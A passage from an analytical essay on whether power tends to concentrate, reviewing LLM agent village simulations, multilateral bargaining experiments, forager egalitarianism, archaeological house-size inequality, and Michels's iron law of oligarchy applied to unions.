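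This resembles the power of an agenda setter, but part of the link is true by definition, because an agent that proposes nothing to others has an authority of zero. The measure also ignores what the others would have done anyway. An agent gets full credit for telling a skilled farmer to farm, much like Dahl's bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right. It was easy to predict what others would do in this village, because the division of labour soon became almost fixed. A better test would compare each agent's decisions with and without the proposal, as Dahl's formula requires.

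When all agents had the same skills, authority was highest among family members who also strongly trusted their communities, though this link weakened once Ji and colleagues accounted for who made the proposals. When each group specialised in a different good, the link disappeared, but authority was still unequal.

Ji and colleagues also removed the parts of the program that made agents react emotionally to one another, judge one another's conduct and keep track of whom they trusted. With DeepSeek-V3, average authority fell by 70 per cent, and the share of proposals that agents addressed to others fell from 44 to 14 per cent. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, average authority fell by 39 per cent. They take this as evidence that the social structure comes more from their design than from the models' training, though they concede they cannot rule out an influence from training data. They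 report a third replication with GPT-4o-mini, but most of its figures in the main comparison are identical to DeepSeek's to the last digit. Two different models are very unlikely to produce such a match, so this replication deserves little weight until someone explains the match.

Authority in this village also brought no material reward. Each community pooled its goods and divided them according to its members' preferences, so an agent did not receive more when others followed its plans. Influential agents also could not change the sharing rule, which the programmers had fixed in advance.

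## Laboratory experiments with people

Laboratory experiments vary the rules for human players, who bring whatever ambition or sense of fairness they have. In the bargaining experiments below, students in groups of three bargained by computer over how to divide money. Researchers changed one rule, such as who could propose a division or whether anyone had a veto, and compared the results.

### Proposers who ask for less

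Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, analysed every experiment through 2018 on Baron and Ferejohn's game with majority voting. People broadly do what the model predicts. Proposers most often offer a share to just enough members for a majority, they ask for more than they offer, and most groups agree without delay. But proposers get much less than the model predicts, as Frechette and colleagues had found earlier.

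The pooled data also show that members retaliate against failed proposers and those who supported them, whereas in the model a proposer who fails has the same prospects as everyone else in the next round.

Retaliation gives even a selfish proposer a reason to share. Suppose three people have 200 tokens to divide, and the sum shrinks to 160 if the first proposal fails. The model predicts that the proposer will keep 147 tokens and offer one partner 53. Suppose also that an offer of 100 would certainly pass. If the others don't retaliate after a rejection, she can still expect 53 tokens, so the lower offer is better for her if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of passing. If they shut her out, she gets something only when chance makes her the proposer again. Her expected share after a rejection is then about 39 tokens, so the lower offer needs a 57 per cent chance of passing.

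Proposers may therefore share out of caution as well as fairness. Baranski and Morton find that both experience and communication move groups closer to the model's unequal division, so some of the equality among beginners would probably fade. Communication probably has this effect partly because two members who can message the proposer privately may underbid each other for a place in the majority.

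### When the last division stays in force

In *The dynamics of distributive politics*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2012) tested the kind of game that Kalandrakis analysed, where each division remains the default until a majority replaces it. Groups of three Princeton students divided 60 units in every round. The computer picked one member's proposal at random, the group voted on it, and a die roll determined whether there would be another round. The chance of another round stands in for patience, because players should give less weight to a round they may not reach.

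If the players want only money, the model predicts that each new proposer will soon be taking nearly everything. The outcomes were much more equal:

| Who held the money | 75% chance of another round | 83% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly one member | 26% | 11% |
| Mostly two members | 65% | 45% |
| All three, in similar amounts | 10% | 43% |

Groups with a higher chance of continuing were far more equal, although the model predicts no difference between the two columns. An even split survived 88 per cent of rounds in those groups, compared with 42 per cent in the others. Only 12 students played the version with an 83 per cent chance of continuing, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

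Battaglini and Palfrey attribute the equal splits to a preference for steady income. Suppose a player's satisfaction with a round is the square root of what they receive, which is close to their estimate for the two versions combined. If the three members take turns receiving all 60 units, a player's average satisfaction is √60/3, or 2.6. If two randomly chosen members split the units equally each round, it is 3.7, and if everyone always gets 20, it is 4.5. A selfish player can therefore prefer an equal split, especially if the game is likely to last.

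A weakness of this explanation is that anyone who cared only about total earnings had little reason to want steady income within a game. The students were paid for every round of every game, so good and bad rounds would largely have cancelled out by the end of the session. The players may instead have reached an understanding that anyone who broke an equal split would suffer for it later.

Concern for fairness does not explain the results well either. Battaglini and Palfrey also had 21 students play two simpler games, in which a group could choose only among four divisions. In both games, one division gave each member 20 units. In the first game, each of the other three divisions gave two members 30 units and the third member nothing. In the second, each gave one member 30 units and the other two 15 each.

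Groups chose the equal split in 8 per cent of rounds in the first game, where two members gain by leaving it, and in 63 per cent of rounds in the second, where two members gain by adopting it. In both games, the students usually voted for their own gain. When they could get 30 units by leaving someone else with nothing, they voted for that over the equal split 86 per cent of the time. When the alternative was 15 units for themselves, they voted for the equal split 97 per cent of the time.

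All 21 students played both games, so differences between participants cannot explain the results. Changing the available options was enough to make selfish voting produce equality instead of exclusion.

### One member with a veto

The experiment in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* used a similar game but gave one member of each group a veto. The 96 participants, students at the University of California San Diego, divided 60 units, worth $2, in each round. The chance of another round was 75 per cent in half the sessions and 50 per cent in the others.

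As the model predicts, the veto player's share rose over time. Once it reached two-thirds of the money, it stayed at or above that level in 97 or 98 per cent of rounds. In Battaglini and Palfrey's groups, which had no veto but the same 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, a member who held most of the money still held it in the next round only 34 per cent of the time, about as often as the richest member was randomly chosen as proposer. The two experiments used students at different universities, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

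Veto players also increased their share in the way Nunnari's model describes. In their proposals that passed in the 75 per cent sessions, they took an average of 17 units from the richer of the other two members, gave 9 of these to the poorer one and kept 8. In the 50 per cent sessions, they took 21, gave away 8 and kept 13. Partners who expected to meet the veto player again demanded more units in return for their votes.

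People held on to near-equal splits longer than the model predicts. In the model, a division that gives everyone at least a quarter of the money collapses at once, but such divisions survived 80 per cent of rounds in the 75 per cent sessions and 55 per cent in the others. This delayed the veto player's rise, and many games ended before it was complete. Veto players held two-thirds or more of the money in only 36 per cent of rounds in the more patient groups and 43 per cent in the less patient ones.

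Those figures understate what the rule would do with more time, because games lasted only four rounds on average in the first case and two in the second. A rough calculation from Nunnari's rates of change suggests that if a group kept playing the same way for much longer, the veto player would have at least two-thirds of the money about four-fifths of the time. People might change their behaviour once they saw where the game was heading, but under this rule they would have to persuade the veto player to give something back.

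### Voting to keep the agenda setter

In the experiments described so far, the proposer was chosen at random in every round. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020), in *Persistence of power*, tested what happens when members can keep the same proposer. In their experiment, 105 New York University students divided budgets of 200 tokens in groups of three. After each budget there was a 70 per cent chance of another. Members could send one another public or private messages before each proposal.

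In one version, the computer drew a new agenda setter at random for each budget. In the other, a setter whose budget had passed stayed in the post if a majority voted to keep them. If the vote failed, the computer drew a setter at random.

The standard model, in which members ignore the past, predicts that the vote will make no difference. The setter should take 147 tokens and give a randomly chosen partner 53. Each of the other two members can expect an average of 27 tokens if the setter stays, but 67 if there is a new draw, so they should vote the setter out every time.

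| | New setter drawn at random | Members vote on the setter |
|---|---|---|
| Same setter for the first four budgets | 8.8% | 91.7% |
| Average earnings of the first setter | 265 tokens | 355 tokens |
| Budgets shared by two members | 28% | 58% |
| Budgets shared by all three | 72% | 42% |

Almost every group that could keep its setter did so. The members could have rotated power at no cost, and according to the model, two out of three of them would have gained from doing so.

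Members kept the setter because they took past budgets into account. Setters who shared the tokens with only one partner picked the same partner again 90 per cent of the time and usually offered the same amount. A partner who gets 100 tokens from every budget has a good reason to vote for the setter, because after a new draw the next setter might choose the third member instead. The setter has a reason to keep paying because the partner can remove the setter after any budget. The arrangement resembles Myerson's court, where a leader attracts support because supporters can remove the leader.

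Setters were less greedy than the model predicts but kept their advantage for longer. If the 355 tokens cover four budgets, the first setter received about 89 tokens from each. The model predicts a similar total of 347, but with 147 from the first budget and an average of 67 from each later one. The setter's lead would have faded over time in the model, but it kept growing in the experiment. Members' average earnings clustered around an equal share when the computer drew the setters, and around zero, 67 and 100 tokens per budget when members voted.

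The right to decide can thus become concentrated even when the money does not. Under the voting rule, all three members shared the tokens equally in 27 per cent of outcomes and unequally in another 16 per cent. Only two members shared them in the rest, equally in 31 per cent of outcomes and unequally in 26 per cent. Agranov and colleagues conclude that a committee's partisanship may depend less on its rules than on which of many possible understandings its members reach.

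Two features of the experiment made it easy for setters to stay. Nobody could stand against them, so a partner who voted a setter out faced a lottery for the next setter rather than choosing a rival with a better offer. A challenger who could promise and deliver 110 tokens to the partner might have broken up many of these pairs. The students also expected only three or four budgets together before moving to new groups, which left little time for the third member to win the partner over or for the pair to fall out.

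The experiment shows that people will keep a leader they could easily have replaced. But in a group of three, two people sharing the money are a majority, so the experiment cannot show whether most of a large population would end up with nothing.

### Seeing one's own expulsion coming

The junta with powers of 3, 4 and 5 holds together only because its members foresee who would be expelled next. If real people failed to look that far ahead, Tullock's prediction of one-man rule would be more plausible.

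*Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) tested this in an experiment with a simplified coalition game. In the general form of the game, players have different amounts of power, and the most powerful coalition wins a prize and divides it among its members.

Many participants played short-sightedly at first, but with experience they became more strategic, and more of them behaved as the model predicts. Jandoc also found rational behaviour early on, especially among participants who knew that many of their opponents were short-sighted.

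A player's rational choice depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose the same junta expects to divide an income of 100 in each of three years. Ann gets 43 in total if she joins Bob against Cat, 75 if she refuses and peace lasts, and nothing if she refuses and the other two expel her at once. She should refuse only if she thinks peace has at least a 57 per cent chance of lasting. A far-sighted player among short-sighted ones may therefore have to join one player against another, and an observer could easily mistake her for a short-sighted player.

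Learning is also easier in a laboratory. A student who helps to expel someone and is then expelled loses a few dollars and can play the next game differently, whereas Kamenev and Zinoviev had no chance to apply what they had learned. The short-sighted play of beginners may therefore be a better guide than that of experienced players to how a junta behaves when its members have never been in one before. However, officers with their lives at stake probably think harder than students, and they may know one another well enough to guess who will turn on whom.

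### Giving away the power to punish

People may also hand over power because they want someone else to use it. Gross and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Building the Leviathan* with a public goods game, in which group members decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. Each member earns the most by contributing nothing while the others contribute. Members could punish one another by reducing each other's earnings, and in one version they could also transfer this power to someone else.

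An invented example shows why transferring the power to punish can help. Suppose five people have 20 tokens each, and every token put in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of them. Someone who keeps all 20 tokens ends up 12 tokens better off than if they had contributed them. If a punisher must spend one token to destroy one of that person's tokens, wiping out the gain costs 12 tokens, and most people will leave the job to others. If three other members transfer their power to the punisher, so that each token spent destroys four, the cost falls to 3 tokens.

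Free riding persisted when everyone kept their own power to punish, but groups sustained cooperation when members could transfer it. Contributors who did not want to punish transferred their power to members who were willing to punish for the benefit of the group. Power became more concentrated because the people giving it up expected to gain, much as Powers and Lehmann's simulated followers accept leaders who are useful enough.

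The result does not depend on anyone seizing power or campaigning for it. But the power members transferred was unusually safe, because a powerful member could punish others by destroying their tokens but could not take the tokens for himself. A ruler who can keep what he takes poses a much greater risk, and the experiment does not show that people would hand over that kind of power as willingly.

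### Paying for the right to decide

All of these results could occur even if no one enjoyed power. To test whether people enjoy power, researchers have to separate the right to decide from the money that usually comes with it.

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening paired participants as principals and agents. The principal began with the right to choose a project. Both could put costly effort into finding out which projects were good, but they preferred different ones. The principal could keep the right to choose or give it to the agent, who would then have more reason to search. Principals often kept it even in versions where they would have earned more by giving it away. People in control also put in more effort than was profitable, while many subordinates put in less than was profitable.

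This is suggestive, but principals might instead have kept control because they doubted that the agent would work hard or disliked the risk of depending on someone else. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a test designed to rule out these explanations.

The experimenters first asked each principal how much effort an agent would have to promise before the principal would give up control. At that level of effort, the principal should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. Each option amounts to a lottery, with known chances of known payoffs for both people. Later, the same principals valued these lotteries without any decision attached.

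If people care only about payoffs, they should value the two lotteries equally. Suppose instead that a principal values the lottery from keeping control at 60 and the lottery from giving it up at 70. Since the principal was indifferent when the choice also decided who had control, control itself must have been worth 10. On average, participants valued the lottery from giving up control about 17 per cent more, and a large majority placed some value on control for its own sake. Doubts about the agent cannot explain the difference, because participants knew the odds in both lotteries. A general dislike of risk cannot explain it either, because the same people valued both.

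People who value control may still want only to run their own affairs, not other people's. This method cannot separate these motives because the principal's decision affected both people's earnings. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) isolated power over others by letting participants accept a lower payoff in return for determining someone else's, with no other benefit to themselves. A substantial fraction accepted, and they valued this power more when they determined the other person's outcome directly. How much they valued it also depended on how much discretion they had.

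These experiments show that some people will pay a few dollars for power, but not that they want it enough to overturn a government. A 17 per cent premium on a small lottery is weak evidence of what someone would risk for a presidency, where failure may mean prison and the prize includes status and safety as well as control.

A taste for deciding also would not explain why the groups studied by Agranov and colleagues kept their setters. If the other two members had wanted the post for its own sake, they would have had an extra reason to vote for a new draw. They voted to keep the setter, so the benefits of a reliable partnership outweighed any taste for deciding.

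A taste for power could matter more when people choose whether to seek it. In the bargaining experiments, the computer chose the first setter at random, so people who loved power and people who were indifferent to it had the same chance of getting the post. In elections and promotions, people usually choose whether to compete. If a post pays $10,000 less than other work and its only advantage is power, only people who value that power at more than $10,000 will apply, however rare they are.

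## Small-scale societies and the archaeological record

Bargaining experiments with students last an hour or two, but members of a foraging band, who live by hunting and gathering, depend on one another for years. Many foragers live in bands of 30 to 50 people that move camp several times a year and have no police, courts or hereditary office. If human nature alone were enough to concentrate power, each band should have a ruler, but anthropologists have seldom found one. They disagree about what prevents rulers from emerging, and about whether people lived the same way before farming.

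### How bands restrain would-be rulers

In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999) argues that mobile foragers are equal because they work to stay that way. Some people always try to dominate the others, who join forces to stop them. Boehm calls this a *reverse dominance hierarchy* because the group as a whole dominates its strongest members.

His best-known example comes from the anthropologist Richard Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert. A !Kung hunter who has killed a large animal sits down quietly and, when someone asks, says he saw almost nothing. The people who help him carry the meat complain that the animal is too thin to be worth the walk. A healer told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of other people as his servants, so the group belittles his meat: "In this way we cool his heart and make him gentle."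 The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal hands out the meat. Since the !Kung often trade arrows, the best hunters do not always get this role.

Bands have stronger measures for people who ignore such hints. Boehm's examples include:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ridicule | The Hadza of Tanzania laughed at a man who wanted others to work for him |
| Disobedience | The Arapaho of North America let a chief keep his title but ignored his orders |
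| Temporary exile | The Aranda of Australia sent away an older man who had tried to take over other people's ritual rights |
| Desertion | Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his campaigns became almost suicidal |
| Killing | The Netsilik Inuit of Canada executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them |

In one of the most detailed cases, the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with an Inuit band in the 1960s as an adopted daughter. After she lost her temper and interfered in a decision that belonged to the whole group, the band kept her at a distance for three months. Briggs put more weight on her displays of anger, while Boehm put more on her attempt to decide for others, so what the group was punishing is open to dispute even in this well-recorded case.

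Killing a bully is risky because he may attack whoever speaks up first, and his relatives may avenge him. Weapons reduce the first risk, since a Hadza hunter can kill a much stronger man in an ambush or while the man is asleep. To avoid revenge, bands often agree on the killing together and ask one of the bully's own relatives to carry it out.

Boehm's evidence is broad but not a statistical sample. He surveyed hundreds of societies, including settled and herding tribes as well as foragers, and estimated that he had covered about half of the ethnography published in English or French. He favoured the better accounts. Scores of studies of foragers yielded only a few dozen usable reports of people restraining a would-be ruler. These reports come from Africa, Asia, Australia and the Americas, but those of executions come from only three continents. Boehm suggests anthropologists missed many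 cases because their visits were short and colonial governments discouraged such killings. This is plausible, but it means his belief in a universal pattern goes beyond his evidence.

Boehm also looked for counterexamples. The closest was a shaman in Greenland who killed repeatedly and whose frightened neighbours had not punished him by the time the observers left. Boehm knew of no mobile band in which a bully ruled for life or passed his power to a successor. If he is right, power did not concentrate in these bands in the sense used here. But the equality he describes held mainly among male heads of household, and many of them dominated their wives.

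Other anthropologists have argued that this equality arises without deliberate effort. They argue that people who move often cannot accumulate much, that scattered food is hard to monopolise, and that constantly changing membership makes it difficult to build a following. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), Boehm objects that none of these explanations covers all egalitarian societies, some of which are settled gardeners. Egalitarian societies do share small groups and a dislike of bossy leaders.

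The two kinds of explanation are compatible, because people who already move around can desert more easily. The few foragers who became hierarchical, such as the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest and the Calusa of Florida, were relatively settled.

Boehm infers that humans have an innate tendency to dominate, which they share with the African apes, and an equally strong dislike of being dominated. The need for enforcement is weaker evidence of a tendency to dominate than it seems, because a few ambitious people are enough to make enforcement necessary. If one adult in 20 wants to dominate the rest, a band of 15 adults has a 54 per cent chance of containing at least one such person. Whether this ambition is common or rare, it does not produce rulers where everyone else can combine against anyone who tries to dominate. Calmettes and Weiss's simulated agents became equal in the same way.

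### Equality before farming

Boehm assumes that humans lived in egalitarian bands for thousands of generations, until about 12,000 years ago. The Conversation's *The origins of human society are more complex than we thought* traces this view to a conference of anthropologists in 1966. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that the view is too uniform. They reviewed findings from 34 regions of the world and concluded that people without agriculture often lived in groups that were larger, more settled and more unequal than such bands.

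They also doubt that recent foragers are a good guide to ancient ones. By the time anthropologists arrived, farmers and states had taken over much of the best land. Foragers who once lived beside rich fishing grounds, which are worth settling beside and defending, are therefore probably under-represented in the ethnographic record.

This criticism leaves Boehm's account of mobile bands largely intact, but it implies that such bands were one of several kinds of early society and that hierarchy could arise before farming.

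In *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'*, Wengrow and Graeber (2015) propose that Ice Age foragers deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality as the seasons changed. They start from the grand burials and monuments that some foragers built between 40,000 and 10,000 years ago, which other archaeologists often interpret as signs of rank.

One of their parallels is the Cheyenne and Lakota of the North American plains, who spent much of the year in small bands but gathered in large camps for the buffalo hunt. During the hunting season they appointed a police force that could whip or imprison anyone who endangered the hunt, but its authority ended with the season. These societies could therefore create strong authority without making it permanent.

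It is much harder to establish whether people did this in the Ice Age, because a police force that disbands every autumn leaves almost nothing for archaeologists to find. A rich grave shows that a community worked hard to honour someone, but not that the dead person had ever given orders.

### What parents can pass on

Mobile foragers also have little to leave to their children. In 2009 Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues studied how wealth is inherited in 21 small-scale societies. They distinguished three kinds of wealth, which Dow and Reed describe in *The economics of early inequality* (2023). *Embodied* wealth consists of personal qualities such as strength, *relational* wealth of ties to people such as exchange partners, and *material* wealth of things such as land and cattle.

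*Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* explains the usual measure of how much wealth stays in a family. The coefficient of transmission, β, shows how far differences between parents reappear among their children. At β = 0.5, for instance, parents who are 10 per cent richer than average have children who are about 5 per cent richer than average. The table shows what would typically happen to the descendants of a family with four times the average wealth:

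| β | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 times average | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues found that foragers passed on little of their wealth, as did horticulturalists, who grow crops without ploughs or a market in land. Herders and plough farmers passed on much more, and their societies were more unequal. The difference comes largely from what each way of life depends on. A good hunter cannot pass his eyesight on to his son, and his friends may not befriend his son, but a herder can leave his son the whole herd. Herds also multiply, and large ones can grow faster than small ones.

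For comparison, *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* reports correlations of 0.15 to 0.65 between parents' and children's incomes in various countries over the past few centuries.

Inheritance can make inequality last even if luck creates all of it. Suppose that luck adds the same amount of variance, σ², to the logarithm of wealth in every generation. In the long run, the total variance is:

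σ²/(1 − β²)

This is 1.04σ² when β = 0.2 and 2.8σ² when β = 0.8. At β = 1, where children keep all of their parents' advantage, it grows without limit, much as inequality keeps growing in the yard-sale model. At any lower value it levels off. Stronger inheritance therefore makes a society more unequal, even if nobody wants power, but doesn't leave one family with everything.

The evidence is limited because it covers only twenty-one societies and because Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues relied on expert ethnographers to judge how much each kind of wealth mattered in each economy.

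### House sizes over ten thousand years

Archaeologists can't ask Stone Age farmers about inheritance, so they measure houses and summarise the differences within a settlement with the Gini coefficient. This is the average difference in size between two houses picked at random, allowing the same house to be picked twice, divided by twice the average house size. If five houses have floors of 20, 30, 30, 50 and 70 square metres, the average difference is 19.2 and the average size is 40, so the coefficient is 19.2/80 = 0.24. With floors of 10, 20, 20, 30 and 120 square metres, it is 0.46.

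Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, compiled measurements of 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites, covering more than 10,000 years. To compare regions, they counted time in each from when farming became common there. They also recorded each settlement's place in the local hierarchy, from an isolated hamlet to a capital with several tiers of smaller settlements below it.

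In small settlements that belonged to no hierarchy, the typical Gini coefficient was just under 0.25, whether or not people farmed. Lasting inequality usually appeared more than a thousand years after farming began. Almost all the increase in inequality occurred in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy, and the largest differences were at the top. Among the big Mesopotamian cities in the sample, the lowest coefficient was 0.45.

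Inequality also rose where land became scarcer than labour. While there is spare land, a family with a bad deal can clear a field elsewhere. Once people depend on irrigated or terraced fields, whoever holds them has something others cannot easily replace. Europe fits this explanation. Farmers there kept founding new villages to the west and north, and inequality in the leading settlements did not start to rise until about 2,500 years after farming arrived. Powers and Lehmann's simulated leaders likewise took less when their followers could safely leave.

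Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, used essentially the same data to ask how closely inequality follows hierarchy and population. The number of levels in a society's hierarchy explained only 16 per cent of the variation in Gini coefficients across all sites, 22 per cent across top-ranked settlements, and 27 per cent across sites with at least 50 measured houses. Population was also only weakly linked to inequality. The most unequal places were in large, hierarchical societies, but many places in such societies were fairly equal.

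Feinman and colleagues conclude that scale creates the potential for inequality and that governance helps to determine how much of that potential is realised. Inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended around 410 but rose in central Mexico after the city of Teotihuacan declined around 600, which supports the idea that inequality does not depend on scale alone. But governance cannot account for all the variation that hierarchy leaves unexplained. Hierarchy explains more of the variation when the sample contains only sites with many houses, which suggests that some of the rest is measurement error.

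In some regions, farming villages stayed equal for a very long time. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (2025) documents one such case. The Carpathian Basin in central Europe had an average Gini coefficient of 0.210 in the earlier part of prehistory and 0.202 in the later part, with a gap of nearly two thousand years between them, according to *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (2025).

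At Çatalhöyük, a large early farming settlement in what is now Turkey, inequality rose for a time and then fell. *But some were more equal than others* (2024) suggests that the residents may have reduced it on purpose, which would be an example of Boehm's mechanism among farmers. Archaeologists cannot confirm that motive from house plans and storage bins.

These data also bear on the claim that power or wealth always concentrates given enough time. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* (2025) reports that settlements that lasted longer tended to be slightly more unequal. But how long people had already lived in a settlement did not predict its inequality, so age alone did not make settlements unequal, whereas in the yard-sale model it would have.

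House size reflects differences in income well in preindustrial societies but understates differences in wealth, according to *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* (2025). Measured inequality also depends on which houses are compared, a problem that *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* (2025) examines. If every house in one village has 30 square metres and every house in a neighbouring village with the same number of houses has 90, each village has a Gini coefficient of zero, but the two together have one of 0.25. None of these figures would reflect the power of a lord who controlled both villages from a third.

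House size is an even less reliable measure of power. Among the Assiniboin of North America, the chief tended to be the poorest man in the camp, because people expected him to give things away. Feinman and colleagues also point out that neither a society's size nor the number of levels in its government reliably shows how much one person controls its decisions.

### Why large states grew

In 2022 Peter Turchin and colleagues tested rival theories about the growth of large, complex societies. In some theories, states grew because they provided public goods, such as irrigation or internal order. In others, they grew out of class struggle, as the rich sought protection from the poor, or out of war between societies. The team used data from Seshat, a databank on past societies, to test 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations and see which best predicted later growth.

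The best-supported model combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, particularly iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. This favours war and productive farming as the main causes, with less support for the theories about public goods and class struggle.

If war drove the growth of states, power may have become concentrated even where people were good at restraining their own leaders. An egalitarian village may still lose a war to a neighbour with cavalry. Kohler and colleagues find that small, independent settlements disappear from their sample about 6,500 years after farming began, which they attribute to larger societies disrupting or absorbing them.

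However, a large state need not be a dictatorship, so growth in its size and complexity is only indirect evidence of how few people controlled it. The databank probably also contains more about states that left writing and monuments than about alliances of villages that stayed independent for centuries and left neither.

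## Parties, unions, online communities and governments

Parties, unions and governments keep minutes, election results and lists of ministers, so researchers can check who was in charge, whether anyone could remove them and how often that happened. Archaeological evidence, such as the size of a ruler's house, rarely shows who made which decision.

### How leaders take over a party

Michels's main example was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), in which he was active from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The SPD was the largest socialist party in the world and wanted to make Germany democratic, so it was a good test of whether members could control a large party. Michels concluded that the SPD's members did not control it.

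His argument starts with the size of the organization. A thousand members cannot easily meet for every decision, and ten thousand could not even hear the speaker, so members appoint delegates. At first, the members control these delegates tightly. In an early league of Italian farm workers, the chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and could not negotiate over wages without written authority signed by every member. Some early English unions filled such posts by rotation or by lot.

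These controls weaken as the work gets harder. A delegate who deals with tax bills or labour law needs training, so members stop choosing delegates by lot. From 1906 the SPD ran a school in Berlin for future officials. Of the 141 students Michels counted, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got a job in it straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work.

Officials then gain advantages over the people who appointed them. Drochon lists three: they know more about the party's business, they control its newspapers, and they get far more practice at giving speeches and running meetings.

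Most members leave the work of running the organization to its leaders. Michels estimated that a party's enrolled members were only a tenth to a thirtieth of its voters. Fewer still went to meetings, and about half a dozen people sat on the executive committee. He thought most members were delighted that somebody else would do the work.

Leaders also come to want to keep their jobs. A worker who becomes a paid official depends on the party's survival for a living and may have to return to the factory after losing an election. In some German towns, leaders took turns proposing one another as delegates to party congresses. In 1906, 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies resigned after a dispute with party members over a general strike. Voters re-elected 21 of them, which strengthened their position.

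| Step in the argument | Structure or psychology? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Large groups need delegates | Structure | Cheap ways to meet and vote at a distance |
| Delegates gain skills and control information | Structure | Well-informed members, independent newspapers |
| Most members stay passive | Psychology, according to Michels | A small group of active critics |
| Leaders want to keep their posts | Psychology, though salaries contribute | Pay close to what members earn |

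Michels gave more weight to the practical needs of organisation than to character, and his theory may depend on character even less than he realised. He blamed passivity on the masses' need for guidance, but a member with one vote among hundreds of thousands has little reason to study the accounts, whatever her character. The weaker players in Papazyan's model give up competing for a similar reason.

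The need for experts explains why a party has few leaders, but not why it keeps the same ones. A party that cannot replace all its officials overnight could still replace a fifth of them every year. Michels admitted that members can change their leaders, and he thought rivals were the main threat to anyone in office. He expected successful rivals to end up behaving like the leaders they had attacked. Members might be no better off under them, but the same small group would no longer be in control.

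Max Weber, Michels's mentor, objected in a letter of December 1910 that domination can be mutual. A shoemaker has power over his customers because he knows how to make boots, and they have power over him because they pay him. Drochon points out that SPD leaders were probably doing what most members wanted when they gave up revolution for better living conditions. Michels treated this change as evidence that the leaders had escaped the members' control, but leaders fully under that control would have made it too.

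The effect of growth also depends on how a party begins. Growth takes influence away from most members of a party that starts as a small club of equals, but in one that starts as the following of a single charismatic founder, a bureaucracy with elected committees may give more people a say.

Michels's experience of the party was unusual. His branch, in the university town of Marburg, was small, and many of its members were printers who deferred to the educated authors whose books they printed. The best-known exception to his law also came from printers, in North America.

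### A union with two parties

The International Typographical Union had two permanent parties that competed for its offices. Lipset, who had found Michels's argument persuasive, wrote a student paper about this exception in 1943. He later studied the union with Martin Trow and James Coleman, and they published their book *Union Democracy* in 1956.

They surveyed 434 ordinary members in New York, along with workplace representatives and the leaders of both parties. Lipset (1988) recalled that they sampled workplaces instead of individuals to compare similar men in large and small print shops. Men with similar backgrounds behaved differently in different surroundings, which suggests that character did not fully explain how active they were.

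Levi, Olson and colleagues (2008), in *Union Democracy Reexamined*, summarise the conditions that Lipset, Trow and Coleman thought kept the union competitive. Each makes a step in Michels's argument less likely:

- Printers were skilled and well educated, so officials had less of an advantage in knowledge.
- Local branches were largely independent, which gave challengers somewhere to build support.
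- Printers spent much of their free time together, so news could spread without the leaders' help.
- Officials earned little more than members, so losing office was not a financial disaster.

AcaWiki's *Union democracy* notes that the book mostly compares two factors at a time, so it cannot show how much each condition contributed. Lipset also chose the union because it looked like an exception, so the case is little evidence of how common such unions are. Competition was also limited to a narrow group. Strauss (1991), in a survey also titled *Union Democracy*, says that the printers' union failed the test of being open to women and minorities.

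Its democracy may not have lasted either. According to Levi and colleagues, Stratton re-examined the union in 1989 and found that it had drifted towards oligarchy. Yet Strauss includes the printers in a list of American unions whose sitting leaders had recently lost elections, so any drift had not protected its leaders from defeat.

The union of dockworkers on the American West Coast is a second exception, although, unlike the printers' union, it had neither highly educated members nor a permanent opposition party. Levi and colleagues attribute much of its democracy to its hiring hall, which it won after a strike in 1934. Before then, employers picked workers each day and often took bribes. The hall shared out work fairly and brought members together daily, so they could talk politics while they waited for a shift. Levi and colleagues say the union stayed democratic even after shipping containers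 transformed the work and reduced its membership.

However, Harry Bridges was president of this union from 1937 to 1977. It was among the most oligarchic organisations in the country when measured by turnover at the top, but among the most democratic when measured by whether members could overrule their leaders.

Re-election is therefore ambiguous evidence of entrenchment. Strauss reports that presidents in most unions in most countries win until they retire, which may mean that they are autocrats or that they do what members want. A president who retires mid-term is a better sign of entrenchment, because the executive board can then appoint a successor, who enters the next election with the advantages of holding office.

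Low attendance at union meetings also cannot, by itself, explain why some leaders are secure and others are not. Strauss describes two invented branches, based on real ones, in which most members are passive. In a factory branch of 3,000 members, about 3 per cent attend meetings, but leaders often lose elections because their critics work in the same plant and can easily organise. In a branch of 10,000 service workers scattered among small employers, the manager wins every four years without an opponent.

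In most American unions, convention delegates elect the president. Labor Notes' *Direct Elections for Labor Leaders Make for More Militant Unions* reports that members elect their top leaders directly in six of the 20 largest American unions, which have 2.7 million of the 13.3 million members. It is unclear how much the method of election matters. Strauss cites one study that found closer contests when members voted directly, and another that concluded conventions may give local branches more control.

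### Whether anyone can test the law

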